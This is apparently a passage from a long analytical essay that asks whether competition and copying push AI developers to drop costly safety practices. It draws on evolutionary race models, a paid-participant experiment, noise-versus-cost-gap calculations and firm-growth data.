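The Anh Han and co-authors have built a series of models in which safe and unsafe practices spread by copying. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first. Two developers race through a fixed number of rounds towards a large prize for reaching AI supremacy in some field. In each round they also share an income of 4 units from their current products, in proportion to their speed. A developer that follows safety precautions pays 1 unit per round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and typically moves at speed 1.5, but risks a setback that wipes out all its earnings. In some versions, it may also lose a round's income because customers find out that it is unsafe.

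Some players are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, which means that they start out safe and then repeat whatever their opponent did in the previous round. From time to time, a player compares its average payoff with that of another player and may adopt the other's strategy, with probability

> 1 / (1 + exp(−b × payoff difference))

The payoff difference is the other player's payoff minus that of the player deciding whether to copy. The constant b, the intensity of selection, sets how strongly this difference affects the decision. If b is zero, the player copies half the time whatever the payoffs are, and only drift remains. If b is very large, the player almost always copies someone who earns more and almost never copies someone who earns less.

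The results depend mainly on the length of the race. In a short race, the final prize matters far more than income along the way. If we count only the prize, and set it at 1 unit per round for a developer that wins alone at normal speed, two safe developers finish together and get 0.5 each. A safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe one, which finishes in two-thirds of the time and so gets 1.5 per round if it avoids a setback. Two unsafe developers get 0.75 each if they avoid a setback.

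Two safe developers therefore do better than two unsafe ones if the risk of a setback is above 33 per cent. But copying favours safety only if the risk is above 78 per cent. This assumes that a developer is equally likely to meet either type, in which case a safe one earns 0.25 on average and an unsafe one earns 1.125 times its chance of avoiding a setback. Between 33 and 78 per cent, developers would earn more if they were all safe, but copying leads them to be unsafe.

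In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize. An unsafe developer takes 2.4 of the 4 units against a safe one, but with a 60 per cent risk of losing everything, its expected income is only 0.96. Two safe developers earn 1 unit each after paying for their precautions. At this level of risk, safe and conditionally safe strategies take over. At lower levels of risk, Han and colleagues find that developers can be too cautious for their own collective good, and suggest encouraging more risk-taking. That advice needs care because they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to everyone else, the main reason for worrying about AI safety.

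Adding developers to a race makes safety harder to sustain, because a single unsafe competitor can take the prize from all the safe ones. For a short race between four developers, where having zero, one, two or three unsafe rivals is equally likely, the same calculation gives a threshold of 92 per cent, up from 78.

The models usually draw the competitors in each race from a population of about 100 players, and later work mostly kept this size. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) used up to 1,024 players in networks. Unsafe behaviour became much less common when a few players had far more connections than the rest, but hardly changed when everyone had equally many. This effect probably does little to reduce unsafe behaviour among frontier AI firms, since they all compete with one another and so have equally many connections.

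In a population of 100, copying behaves almost like deterministic selection. In one of the 2019 examples, a short race with a 60 per cent risk, a lone safe player earns about 2 units per round and the unsafe players earn about 31. Although b is only 0.1, a safe player that compares itself with an unsafe one copies it about 95 per cent of the time. With 100 players, even a much weaker bias would usually decide the outcome. The four-firm case requires a separate calculation.

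### Four firms that copy one another

Suppose one careful firm competes with three cheaper ones, and that the careful practice lowers a firm's payoff by the same amount however many firms follow it. Let x be b times this payoff gap. A careful firm that compares itself with a cheaper one drops the practice with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and a cheaper firm making the reverse comparison adopts it with probability 1/(1 + e^x). The ratio of these probabilities is e^x, so at every stage the number of careful firms is e^x times as likely to fall by one as to rise by one.

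This has the same form as the Moran process, with e^(−x) in place of relative fitness. The chance that the lone careful practice spreads to all four firms is therefore

> 1 / (1 + e^x + e^(2x) + e^(3x))

If x is 0.03, this probability is 23.9 per cent, almost the 25 per cent that chance alone would give. If x is 2, it is 0.2 per cent. Selection can therefore be strong even among a few firms if they copy eagerly. A careful practice does about as badly among four firms with an x of 2 as among a hundred firms with an x of 0.03.

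The formula can also be read in a way that bears on Winter's objection. Suppose a board sees the true payoff gap plus some random error and always copies whichever firm looks better. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, which resembles the bell curve, the board's behaviour matches Han's rule exactly, and the standard deviation of the error is about 1.8/b. A low b can therefore describe a board that wants to copy the more successful firm but can't tell clearly which one that is.

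| b × payoff gap | Error in the comparison, as a multiple of the gap | Chance that a careful firm copies a cheaper one it looks at | Chance that the careful practice spreads to all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 60 | 50.7% | 23.9% |
| 0.1 | 18 | 52.5% | 21.4% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 57.4% | 15.1% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 73.1% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 88.1% | 0.2% |

Which row fits an AI developer depends on what its board compares. If the board compares overall growth, a small safety cost is one influence among many, so the error is many times the gap and the top rows apply. If it directly compares the cost of a safety practice, there is hardly any error, and even the bottom row may assume too much. The same company could fit the top row when it considers a rival's research methods and the bottom row when it reviews its own testing budget.

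Eager copying also changes how much it helps to persuade more firms to be careful. When x is 0.03, each additional careful firm adds about 25 percentage points to the careful practice's chance of taking over, as in the Moran process. When x is 2, that chance is only 1.8 per cent with two careful firms and 13.5 per cent with three, which leaves the one cheaper firm an 86.5 per cent chance of setting the practice for everyone. Persuading individual firms then achieves little unless something also reduces the cost or makes the last firm pay it.

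Copying can be fast. With x at 2 and one careful firm at the start, all four firms follow the same practice after an average of 5.1 comparisons. If one randomly chosen board compared its firm with another every three months, that would take about 15 months. When slower growth was the only force, a gap of three percentage points took 117 years to push the careful firm below one per cent of the market. The two figures rest on different assumptions about the strength of selection, but they show why losing a practice is a more urgent danger than losing a firm.

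Assuming a constant gap is a simplification. In Vega-Redondo's model of imitation, described earlier, copying lowers everyone's profit, and in Han's models the reward for being unsafe depends on what the others do. Where one firm wins nearly the whole market, a small difference in speed can make a very large difference in payoff, which raises x even if b stays the same.

### An experiment with paid participants

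In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han tested a version of the race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, with each person playing a technology company. The main analysis covers 338 people. In each round, a safe move advanced a player by 1 step, while an unsafe move advanced them by 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

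The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and the two players split the prize if they tied. But a winner who had played unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a winner who had always played unsafe, and half that for one who had played unsafe half the time.

A very small lead was worth a lot under these rules. If both players played safe for nine rounds, each earned 59 units. A player who made one unsafe move against an opponent who always played safe would finish half a step ahead. Even in the 90 per cent group, this player would have only a 10 per cent risk of a setback and an expected payoff of about 99 units.

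The results did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent did not play safer than those facing 60 per cent, and risk-taking in a separate gambling task did not predict people's choices in the race. After seeing these results, the researchers added a group facing a maximum risk of 10 per cent. From the second round onwards, this group chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent in each of the other groups.

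The findings about rivalry need confirmation because they come from exploratory analyses, which researchers choose after seeing the data. The clearest finding is that people responded to their opponent's last move. In the fullest models, an unsafe move by the opponent almost doubled the odds that a player who had just been safe would turn unsafe. In another model, which allowed each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent response may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

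The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to choose unsafe. This effect was barely significant in one of the two full models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. Falling behind may well push people towards risk, but this experiment provides only suggestive evidence of that.

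Fernández Domingos and Han then fitted a copying model to the results. It had 100 simulated players and the three strategies from the earlier work, plus one that starts unsafe and then repeats the opponent's last move. The model matched the results best when the intensity of selection, b, was very low, at 0.01, and players had a 5 per cent chance of switching to a random strategy. Their more conventional reference case had b at 2 and random switching at 2 per cent. The people in the experiment thus behaved much less consistently than strong selection would predict.

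A small b does not show that selection among AI firms is also very weak, partly because b multiplies a payoff difference, so its size depends on whether payoffs are in pence or billions of dollars. Expected payoffs in this game ran from about 5 to 110 units. In the 10 per cent group's version, if half the population were always safe and half always unsafe, the unsafe players would earn about 53 units more on average. Even with b at 0.01, x, which is b times that difference, would be 0.53. If x stayed at that value among four firms, a careful practice used by only one of them would have a 9.5 per cent chance of taking over, well below the 25 per cent expected from luck.

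The participants also never did the kind of copying that b describes. Each played one race against one opponent and could not see which strategies earned most in other pairs. The fitted b measures how well an imaginary history of copying reproduces the choices people made, so it also reflects their confusion, inattention and differences in temperament. The estimate uses very little data, since the fit compares the model with the typical frequency of unsafe play in only three groups. The researchers also set the rate of random switching by hand.

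Participants could earn at most £5 in bonuses for about 20 minutes' work. An AI developer has months to study its rivals and billions of dollars to lose, which should make its choices more consistent. But the participants knew the exact payoff of every move, which no developer does, so b could be higher or lower for real firms.

The response to an opponent's last move may be more relevant to AI firms than the fitted number, because firms can respond this way without comparing profits. A developer that cuts its testing time as soon as a rival does so does not wait to learn whether the cut was profitable. Winter's objection does not apply to this kind of matching, since the firm only has to see what its rival did. Matching can also protect a careful practice, because conditionally safe firms stay safe as long as they see the others do so.

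Formal promises can support this. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled a race in which developers could agree beforehand to be safe. Those who broke the agreement faced a penalty that slowed them down, while those who never joined could still take risks. In short races, this made developers safer where safety was better for them collectively, without discouraging risk-taking where it was not. Anthropic's scaling policy similarly makes some delays conditional on its competitors' safety measures, but without a penalty, and a single relevant competitor without strong measures is enough to release the company from its promise to delay.

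## How long a small cost gap takes to show through noise

Chance may have little effect on a market with only four firms, because the market still has millions of customers. Even a small cost gap would then reliably decide which firm wins.

This objection would be correct if customers' decisions were independent. Suppose two developers each have a million equal customers, and each customer's spending varies at random with a standard deviation of 100 per cent a year. One customer's increase often offsets another's cut, so the standard deviation of a firm's revenue, in percentage terms, falls with the square root of the number of customers. For a million customers, it is 100 per cent divided by 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. Both firms' revenues vary, so the difference between their growth rates has a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. A cost gap of three percentage points is 21 times as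 large, so the careful firm would almost certainly be behind after one year.

### Shocks that hit the whole firm

An event that affects all of a firm's customers at once does not average out. If a faulty model leads every customer to spend 20 per cent less, the developer loses 20 per cent of its revenue, whether it has a hundred customers or a hundred million. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, gives the example of Walmart. If the company doubled its number of supermarkets, the variance of its growth would not halve, because the same company-wide shocks would hit the new supermarkets too. For a firm with n equal customers, the rule is

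> variance of the firm's growth = (variance of one customer's spending ÷ n) + variance of firm-wide shocks

As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays the same.

Even independent customers average out poorly if they differ greatly in size. If one customer provides 10 per cent of a developer's revenue and a million small ones provide the rest, revenue swings by about 10 per cent a year, as it would with only a hundred equal customers.

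Company data support the view that size gives limited protection against volatility. If large firms were collections of equal, independent parts, a firm 100 times as large as another would be a tenth as volatile. Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud (2024), in *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth*, found that among listed US companies, volatility falls roughly with the fifth root of size. At that rate, the larger firm would be about 40 per cent as volatile as the smaller one. Among the very largest companies, volatility falls even more slowly with size. Gabaix suspects that the decline would also be weaker in a sample that included unlisted firms. It is unclear from these data how much of the volatility comes from firm-wide shocks and how much from dependence on a few big products or customers. Moran and colleagues tested two models based on the second explanation, and neither fully matched the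 data.

### The effective size of a market

Effective population size puts both kinds of noise on one scale. In biologists' idealised population, each member's random contribution to the next generation varies by about 100 per cent, like the customers in the example. Suppose each developer's firm-wide volatility is 28 per cent a year. About 12 or 13 independent customers would produce the same volatility, since 1/0.28² is 12.8. The two firms together therefore have an effective population size of about 25, even though they have two million customers, and another million would hardly change it.

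The objection is therefore right that the number of firms is not the effective population size, but the number of customers is a much worse estimate of it. With an effective size of 25, the drift barrier is about 4 per cent a year, slightly above a cost gap of three percentage points.

This approach also removes a problem with the Moran process, whose results depended on how many years one step lasted. If a generation lasts ten years instead of one, it accumulates ten times as much variance, and the effective size falls from 25 to 2.5. The cost gap per generation rises from 3 to 30 percentage points, so their product, which determines the balance between selection and drift, remains 0.75. The effective size of 25 applies while the two firms are about equally large.

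### Selection in a changing environment

Biologists make a similar distinction between kinds of luck. *Fixation and absorption in a fluctuating environment* (Danino and Shnerb, 2017) explains that a population of n animals fluctuates in proportion to the square root of n if each animal's luck is independent, but in proportion to n if something like a drought affects them all. Most measured populations are closer to the second case. *The dominant–egalitarian transition in species-rich communities* (Kessler, Shnerb and Amir, 2025) counts bad weather that affects only scattered small groups as individual-level noise, because the whole population doesn't share it. By the same test, a budget cut at one hospital is customer-level noise for an AI developer, while a failed model is a firm-wide shock.

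Luck that affects every member of a type at once greatly improves the prospects of a type with a small handicap. In Danino and Shnerb's model, pairs of individuals compete for food, and the winner's offspring replaces the loser. The environment switches at random between favouring one type and favouring the other. Suppose a single newcomer with an average handicap of 3 per cent enters a population of a million. If the environment never changes, it has practically no chance of taking over. *Noise-induced stabilization and fixation in fluctuating environment* (2018) explains that this chance falls exponentially with population size times the handicap. With moderate environmental noise (0.1 on their scale), Danino and Shnerb's formula gives a chance of about 1 in 34,000, which is 29 times the one-in-a-million chance of an equally fit newcomer in a constant environment. A run of good years multiplies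 the newcomer's numbers, so it can spread through a large population in relatively few steps.

But noise that affects both competitors equally cancels out. Melbinger and Vergassola (2015), in *The Impact of Environmental Fluctuations on Evolutionary Fitness Functions*, found that even moderate environmental noise can reduce effective population size by orders of magnitude, but not if both types always experience the same fluctuations. A chip shortage that slows every AI developer by the same percentage leaves their relative sizes unchanged. If two firms each have a volatility of 28 per cent and their shocks are independent, the volatility of their relative size is 40 per cent. If their shocks have a correlation of 0.5, it is 28 per cent. Gabaix found a correlation of just 0.07 in sales growth among the 100 largest US firms, but direct competitors probably share more shocks than companies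 from different industries.

Melbinger and Vergassola also found that a type can make up for slower average growth by being less sensitive to the environment. A firm that grows by 50 per cent one year and shrinks by 50 per cent the next has an average growth rate of zero but has lost a quarter of its size. For moderate swings, this effect lowers a firm's compound annual growth rate by about half the variance of its yearly growth. Safety work that lowered a firm's volatility from 35 to 25 per cent would therefore offset about three percentage points of slower average growth. The cost gaps in the calculations that follow are net of this benefit.

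### The gap against the noise

Let L be the natural logarithm of the careful firm's size divided by a rival's size. The logarithm turns growth into addition, so doubling and halving are steps of equal length. L starts at zero because the two firms start at equal size. In the replicator equation, which has no noise, L falls by the cost gap g each year. We then add independent, normally distributed yearly swings to L, with a standard deviation of s, the volatility of relative size.

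After t years, L has fallen by gt on average. The variances of the yearly swings add up to s²t, so the standard deviation of L is s√t. The careful firm is ahead if L is above zero, which gives

> chance that the careful firm is ahead after t years = Φ(−g√t / s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With g = 0.03 and s = 0.4, the chance is 43 per cent after five years and 41 per cent after ten, compared with 50 per cent if costs were equal. In a four-firm market with the same g and s for each pair, the careful firm has a 17 per cent chance of being the largest after ten years and a 34 per cent chance of being the smallest. Both would be 25 per cent if costs were equal.

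The gap grows in proportion to time, but the noise grows only with the square root of time, so the gap eventually overtakes it. The accumulated gap equals one standard deviation of noise when gt = s√t. Dividing by g√t gives √t = s/g, and therefore

> t = (s/g)²

At a volatility of 0.4, a gap of three points takes about 178 years to show through the noise. Even then, the careful firm would have a 16 per cent chance of being ahead. A gap of 30 points takes under two years at the same volatility.

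| Cost gap (points a year) | Years if s = 0.1 | Years if s = 0.2 | Years if s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 11 | 44 | 178 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Halving the volatility cuts the waiting time to a quarter, because the ratio is squared. If two independent rivals each had the 12 per cent volatility that Gabaix reports for the largest US firms, a three-point gap would take 32 years to match the noise.

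A small mistake can produce a large gap in growth, so the size of a safety budget is a poor guide to g. In *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013) calculated that an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20 per cent can lose almost 95 per cent of his wealth in about 25 years. That loss is equivalent to a gap of about 12 percentage points a year, so it does not contradict the long waits for smaller gaps. Earlier studies with a single asset had found modest losses, but seemingly small mistakes do much more damage when there are many assets.

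The normal distribution is only an approximation. Moran and colleagues report that, across listed US companies, sales change by a factor of more than 150 in about one yearly growth figure in a thousand. The actual distribution also has a sharper peak than the normal, with more years of ordinary growth, which slightly helps the selection view. With the same volatility but a sharply peaked Laplace distribution, the careful firm would be ahead after one year 45 per cent of the time, instead of 47.

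### Luck can still eliminate a firm

Even if a small cost gap takes a long time to show, one of the firms may not survive. Kessler and colleagues show that shared luck eventually leaves one species dominant, even if all are equally fit, unless newcomers keep arriving from outside. A rare species also tends to stay rare for a long time, because even a good year adds few individuals.

A useful question is therefore which firm first becomes k times as large as the other. The quantity e^(2gL/s²) starts at 1, and its average stays there because the effects of the noise and the gap exactly cancel. When the contest ends, the quantity equals K if the careful firm has won and 1/K if the rival has, where K = k^(2g/s²). If p is the careful firm's chance of winning, then pK + (1 − p)/K = 1, so p = 1/(1 + K).

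| Contest ends when one firm is | Chance that the careful firm is the larger | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as large | 44% | 3 years |
| 10 times as large | 30% | 31 years |
| 99 times as large | 15% | 107 years |

These figures again use a gap of three points and a volatility of 0.4. In the last row, the loser holds 1 per cent of a two-firm market. Selection strongly affects which firm falls that far, but the fall takes about a century. The cheaper firm is almost as likely as the careful one to be the first to fall to half its rival's size.

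### If bad luck wears off

The analysis so far assumes that the effects of luck are permanent, as in any random walk. In practice, some of the customers a developer loses may return once it fixes whatever drove them away. If the effects of luck fade while those of the cost gap keep accumulating, selection shows through the noise much sooner.

| Careful firm's chance of being ahead | Luck lasts | A tenth fades each year | Half fades each year |
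|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | 43% | 42% | 37% |
| After 10 years | 41% | 36% | 26% |
| After 20 years | 37% | 26% | 10% |
| Time until the gap equals the noise | 178 years | 31 years | 15 years |

When half of the accumulated luck fades each year, its standard deviation never rises above 0.46. The gap adds 0.03 every year and passes that level after 15 years.

However, the effects of a bad spell can persist after it ends. In the model that Kessler and colleagues use, each species' growth rate returns to normal after a disturbance, but its size still wanders without limit because it never makes up the growth it missed. If good and bad spells in growth last twice as long, s² doubles, and the effect of a cost gap takes twice as long to match the noise. Selection shows sooner only if firms recover the growth they lost.

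The effect of the cost gap must also keep accumulating, and the process that brings customers back may prevent this. Suppose half of any difference in size disappears each year, whether luck or costs caused it. The careful firm then ends up about 6 per cent smaller than its rival on average, with a 45 per cent chance of being larger in any later year. So fading helps the selection view if higher costs permanently slow a firm's investment. If they only make its product slightly less attractive, fading doesn't help that view, and a small cost gap may never show through the noise.

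### A race decided once

The best reply for the selection view is that frontier AI may be a race rather than a slow contest for customers. If the first developer to build a vastly superior system takes the whole market, a careful firm that finishes late cannot recover by having a good year afterwards.

Suppose two developers are equally capable, but safety work delays one by two months. Other factors make each firm's finishing date vary independently, with a standard deviation of four months. The difference between the dates then has a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 months. The careful firm's probability of finishing first is Φ(−2/5.7), or 36 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without the delay. If the careful firm has three such rivals instead of one, the delay lowers its chance from 25 to 14 per cent.

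In the slow market, with a volatility of 0.4, a gap of three points a year would take 22 years to reduce the careful firm's chance of being ahead to 36 per cent. Falling slightly behind also does less harm in an ordinary market, where the company still has nearly half the customers, than in this race, where a company that finishes a week late gets nothing.

The result depends on how uncertain the finishing dates are. The careful firm would win 8 per cent of the time with a standard deviation of one month, and 45 per cent with twelve months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race with a similar measure of technological uncertainty, in which even the smallest lead in capability guarantees victory as the uncertainty approaches zero. Shared delays also make the careful firm's handicap matter more. If both projects depend on the same chip supplier and their finishing dates have a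 correlation of 0.5, its chance of winning falls from 36 to 31 per cent.

Many race models leave out this uncertainty, so they can't show how much a small delay matters. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares language models with people in an AI race game, uses the same speeds as the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. Over the expected nine rounds, a player who is always safe advances nine steps, and one who is always unsafe advances 13.5. The safe player can never overtake the unsafe one, because progress involves no luck. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 model in which the firm with the highest score wins and safety lowers a firm's score. Luck can enter this model through the firms' capabilities. If each firm's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range, and safety lowers one of two firms' scores by 5 per cent of that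 range, that firm still wins 45 per cent of the time.

The two-month example assumes that the firms start at the same point. A careful developer that started two months ahead would win half the time. The example also assumes that safety work never saves time, although testing may prevent a failure that would have taken more than two months to repair. Finally, it assumes that the careful firm still accepts the delay as its rival nears the finish. This may be the least realistic assumption, given how often people chose the unsafe option in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

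The most important assumption is that there is only one race and the winner takes everything. If each new generation of models started another race, with luck independent of earlier races, the careful firm could lose one and win the next. But repeated races would also make its handicap clearer, and it would win at least five out of nine only 19 per cent of the time.

The length of the decisive period also matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies in a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the decisive period lasts 18 months at full speed. Over 18 months of ordinary competition, a three-point gap in growth would leave the careful firm with a 46 per cent chance of being ahead of a given rival. A two-month delay in a race over the same period would be much more serious. In the scenario, the probability of catastrophe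 at full speed is 75 per cent, a figure based on judgment rather than data. If that is even roughly right, a catastrophe may destroy the market that a firm wins by skipping safety work.

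## What company data show about the strength of selection

The calculations so far have assumed that higher costs make a firm grow more slowly. Economists can test this assumption using tax and statistical agency records, which cover the sales and employment of thousands of companies. Most studies measure efficiency by labour productivity, which is the value a firm adds to the materials and services it buys, divided by its number of employees. A developer that hires a hundred safety testers and sells no more than before has lower labour productivity, so low productivity is a reasonable stand-in for a safety cost.

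Researchers usually report the share of the variance in firms' growth that productivity explains. If that share is 15 per cent, and productivity and growth both follow bell curves, the more productive of two randomly chosen firms grows faster about 63 times in 100. If the share is 3 per cent, the figure is 56 in 100, close to the 50 expected by chance.

### Do more efficient firms grow faster?

In *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues tested whether more productive manufacturers grow faster. Their data covered firms with at least 20 employees, in Italy from 1991 to 2004 and in France from 1989 to 2004. They compared each firm's sales growth with its productivity relative to its industry in the same year, and accounted for differences in firms' typical growth rates. More productive firms grew faster in nearly every industry, but the effect was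 weak. They estimated that productivity explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in growth in most industries, and often less than 3 per cent.

Those percentages are probably too low. Bottazzi and colleagues calculate them by multiplying a statistic that averages about 0.12 in both countries by the share of variance that their whole model explains, usually between a fifth and a third. But their formula for the statistic already divides by the total variance of growth, so the multiplication seems to be a mistake. Without it, productivity explains about 12 per cent of the variance in growth.

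That is closer to what Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) found in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*. They studied 36,144 manufacturing firms in four countries between 2000 and 2007, using each firm's current productivity, its productivity the year before and its average productivity. The table gives averages across 22 industries.

| | France | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
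| Variance in growth explained by productivity | 19% | 18% | 14% | 15% |
| Part due to changes in productivity | 18% | 17% | 12% | 12% |
| Part due to the level of productivity | under 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Explained by productivity and other lasting differences between firms | 41% | 66% | 39% | 51% |
| Standard deviation of yearly sales growth | 20% | 28% | 40% | 29% |

The third row matters most for a careful firm because a cost gap is a difference in productivity level. The firm is less efficient than its rivals by the same amount each year. A firm whose productivity rose by 10 per cent relative to its industry typically grew about two percentage points faster that year. A firm that stayed 10 per cent above its earlier level grew only 0.15 to 0.25 points a year faster in the typical industry. Taken literally, even the higher estimate implies that a growth gap of three points would require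 a more than threefold difference in productivity.

These estimates compare a firm with itself at different times, which is not quite the right comparison. Dosi and colleagues also compared firms with one another, using averages over three- or four-year periods. Among food manufacturers, a firm that was 10 per cent more productive than another in both periods grew 0.03 to 0.15 percentage points a year faster, depending on the country.

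Even the link between growth and changes in productivity may not result from selection. A firm that wins a large order sells more with the staff it already has, so its productivity rises because it grew. Dosi and colleagues checked whether growth in one year predicted productivity in later years and concluded that it did not. But that check can't detect an effect within the same year, and most of the link is between growth and productivity changes in the same year.

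The Italian and French data also show that the second step of Friedman's argument is much weaker than the first. His argument requires efficient firms to earn more and then to expand out of those earnings. Productivity explained 35 per cent of the variance in profit margins in Italy and 42 per cent in France, so the first step holds up well. On the same reading of the statistic, though, profit margins explained only 10 per cent of the variance in growth in Italy and 7 per cent in France. Bottazzi and colleagues suggest that managers have a lot of freedom in setting prices and deciding whether to invest, and that imperfect markets let them use it.

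High productivity may even go with slower growth. Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025), in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, used corporate tax records to compare labour productivity with growth in fixed assets such as buildings and equipment. Firms with middling productivity grew faster than those with low or high productivity. If frontier AI firms are at the high end, it is unclear whether higher productivity would speed up or slow down their growth, and by how much.

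### How much growth varies

The volatility assumed earlier for a single firm, 28 per cent a year, is almost the same as the US average in the last row of the table, but industries differ widely. The next table assumes two firms whose luck is independent and lasting. The wait is twice the square of the ratio of one firm's volatility to the cost gap, because the variances of the two firms' growth add.

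| US industry | Standard deviation of yearly sales growth | Years until a three-point gap equals the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 17% | 64 |
| Motor vehicles | 24% | 128 |
| Average of 22 industries | 29% | 187 |
| Computers and electronics | 41% | 374 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 81% | 1,458 |

These waits are overestimates if much of the spread comes from lasting differences between firms rather than yearly luck. In the US data, productivity and other lasting differences account for about half of the variance. Removing that half would cut the average wait from 187 years to about 92. This correction is probably too large, because a run of luck over only seven years can look like a lasting difference, as it did in Denrell's random walks.

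### Which firms close

Even if efficiency is only weakly linked to growth, selection could still work by driving inefficient firms out of business. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) studied this in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, using a survey that followed independent US businesses from their founding in 2004 until 2011. Their survival analysis covers 980 firms and excludes those that merged or were sold.

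Each year, 9.1 per cent of firms in the least productive fifth closed, compared with 4.3 per cent in the most productive fifth. At those rates, 51 per cent of firms that stayed in the bottom fifth for seven years would survive, compared with 74 per cent of those that stayed in the top fifth. In these data, closure depended on the level of productivity and not on recent changes in it, as we would expect if the selection argument is right.

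But many closures had little to do with efficiency. Productivity accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in which firms closed, while location, industry and year together accounted for about 40 per cent. Firms in the top two fifths for productivity made up 29 per cent of all closures. Dosi and colleagues note in their start-up study that Baily and co-authors found almost the same proportion among US manufacturers in the 1970s.

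Profitability had no significant effect on survival, perhaps because promising start-ups often lose money on purpose while they grow, and their investors expect it.

In these data, a small cost gap barely affects survival. According to the fitted model, a firm whose productivity stays 3 per cent lower than its rivals' closes at a rate about 0.5 per cent higher. If its rivals have a 6 per cent chance of closing in a given year, its own chance is 6.03 per cent, or about three extra closures a year among 10,000 such firms.

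The best evidence for selection on efficiency comes from *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), by Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson. They studied US plants that make nearly uniform goods, such as concrete, coffee and ice, so they could count physical output and separate a plant's efficiency from its prices. Less efficient plants were more likely to close, but demand for a plant's product affected its survival more than efficiency did.

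Selection also appears to raise productivity more in some industries than in others. In US services, more productive shops replacing less productive ones contributed strongly to productivity growth, according to work by Foster and co-authors cited in the start-up study. The four-country study, which could not measure entry and exit, found a much smaller effect among manufacturers that stayed in business. Shifts of employment towards more productive firms accounted for only 10 per cent of productivity growth in the median French industry, 9 per cent in the US, 6 per cent in the UK and about zero in Germany. Nearly all the rest came from firms improving what they did.

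Competition can cause such improvement without driving any firm out of business. *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (2026) examines how US car dealers choose between contracts. Dealers facing more competition tended to choose better, and the relationship became stronger when the researchers left out the 461 dealers (11 per cent) that closed during the study. The paper cites a similar finding for ready-mix concrete, where competition raised productivity within firms rather than by removing the worst ones. A Statistics Canada study of nearly all Canadian firms from 2000 to 2019 found that stronger competition was associated with faster productivity growth.

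Competition is more likely to make a careful firm's managers cut costs than to put the firm out of business, and safety tests may be among the costs they cut.

### How a weak pull adds up

Evidence that selection hardly affects individual firms is compatible with evidence that it improves whole industries. Suppose an industry has 1,000 careful firms and 1,000 cheaper ones, with a cost gap of three points and the average US volatility of 29 per cent. The difference in growth between one careful firm and one cheaper firm has a standard deviation of 41 points, and the careful firm grows faster in 47 years out of 100. The difference in average growth between the two groups has a standard deviation of only 1.3 points, so the careful group almost certainly grows more slowly, even in a single year.

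| Comparison | Chance that the careful side grows more slowly in a given year |
|---|---|
| One careful firm, one cheaper firm | 53% |
| One careful firm, average of three cheaper firms | 54% |
| 1,000 careful firms, 1,000 cheaper firms | 99% |

The last row matters to economists who study national productivity, because small yearly shifts among thousands of firms add up to a large gain, but frontier AI is in the second row.

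### Judging giants by small firms

Several problems make these studies an uncertain guide to frontier AI, and they don't all point the same way.

Errors in the data make selection look weaker than it is. If bad accounting or wrong price indexes caused half of the measured variance in productivity, true productivity would explain twice as much of the variance in growth as measured productivity does. A measured share of 15 per cent would mean a true share of 30 per cent, and the more productive of two firms would grow faster 68 times in 100 instead of 63.

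Demand can also distort measures of efficiency, because most datasets record revenue rather than physical output, so a firm that can charge high prices looks efficient. In the study of concrete, coffee and ice, physically efficient plants tended to charge less, so measures based on revenue understated their advantage. For AI, revenue data could hide a benefit of safety. If hospitals pay more for a model they trust, the careful firm may look productive even though it spends more per unit of output.

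Broad industries also include firms that do not compete with each other. The four-country study gives the example of cars, where a Fiat 500 does not compete with an Audi A4 and neither competes with a Ferrari. If productivity differs between these groups for reasons unrelated to competition, industry-wide data can hide real selection within each group. Cantner and co-authors, whose work the start-up study describes, looked only at compact cars sold in Germany and scored each model on its price and four features. They found that market shares in this narrower market followed the replicator equation.

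That result deserves more weight here than a single-market result normally would, because frontier models are closer substitutes than the products of an average manufacturing industry. But it concerns what buyers get for their money, so a safety cost would count against a model only if it raised the price or made the product worse.

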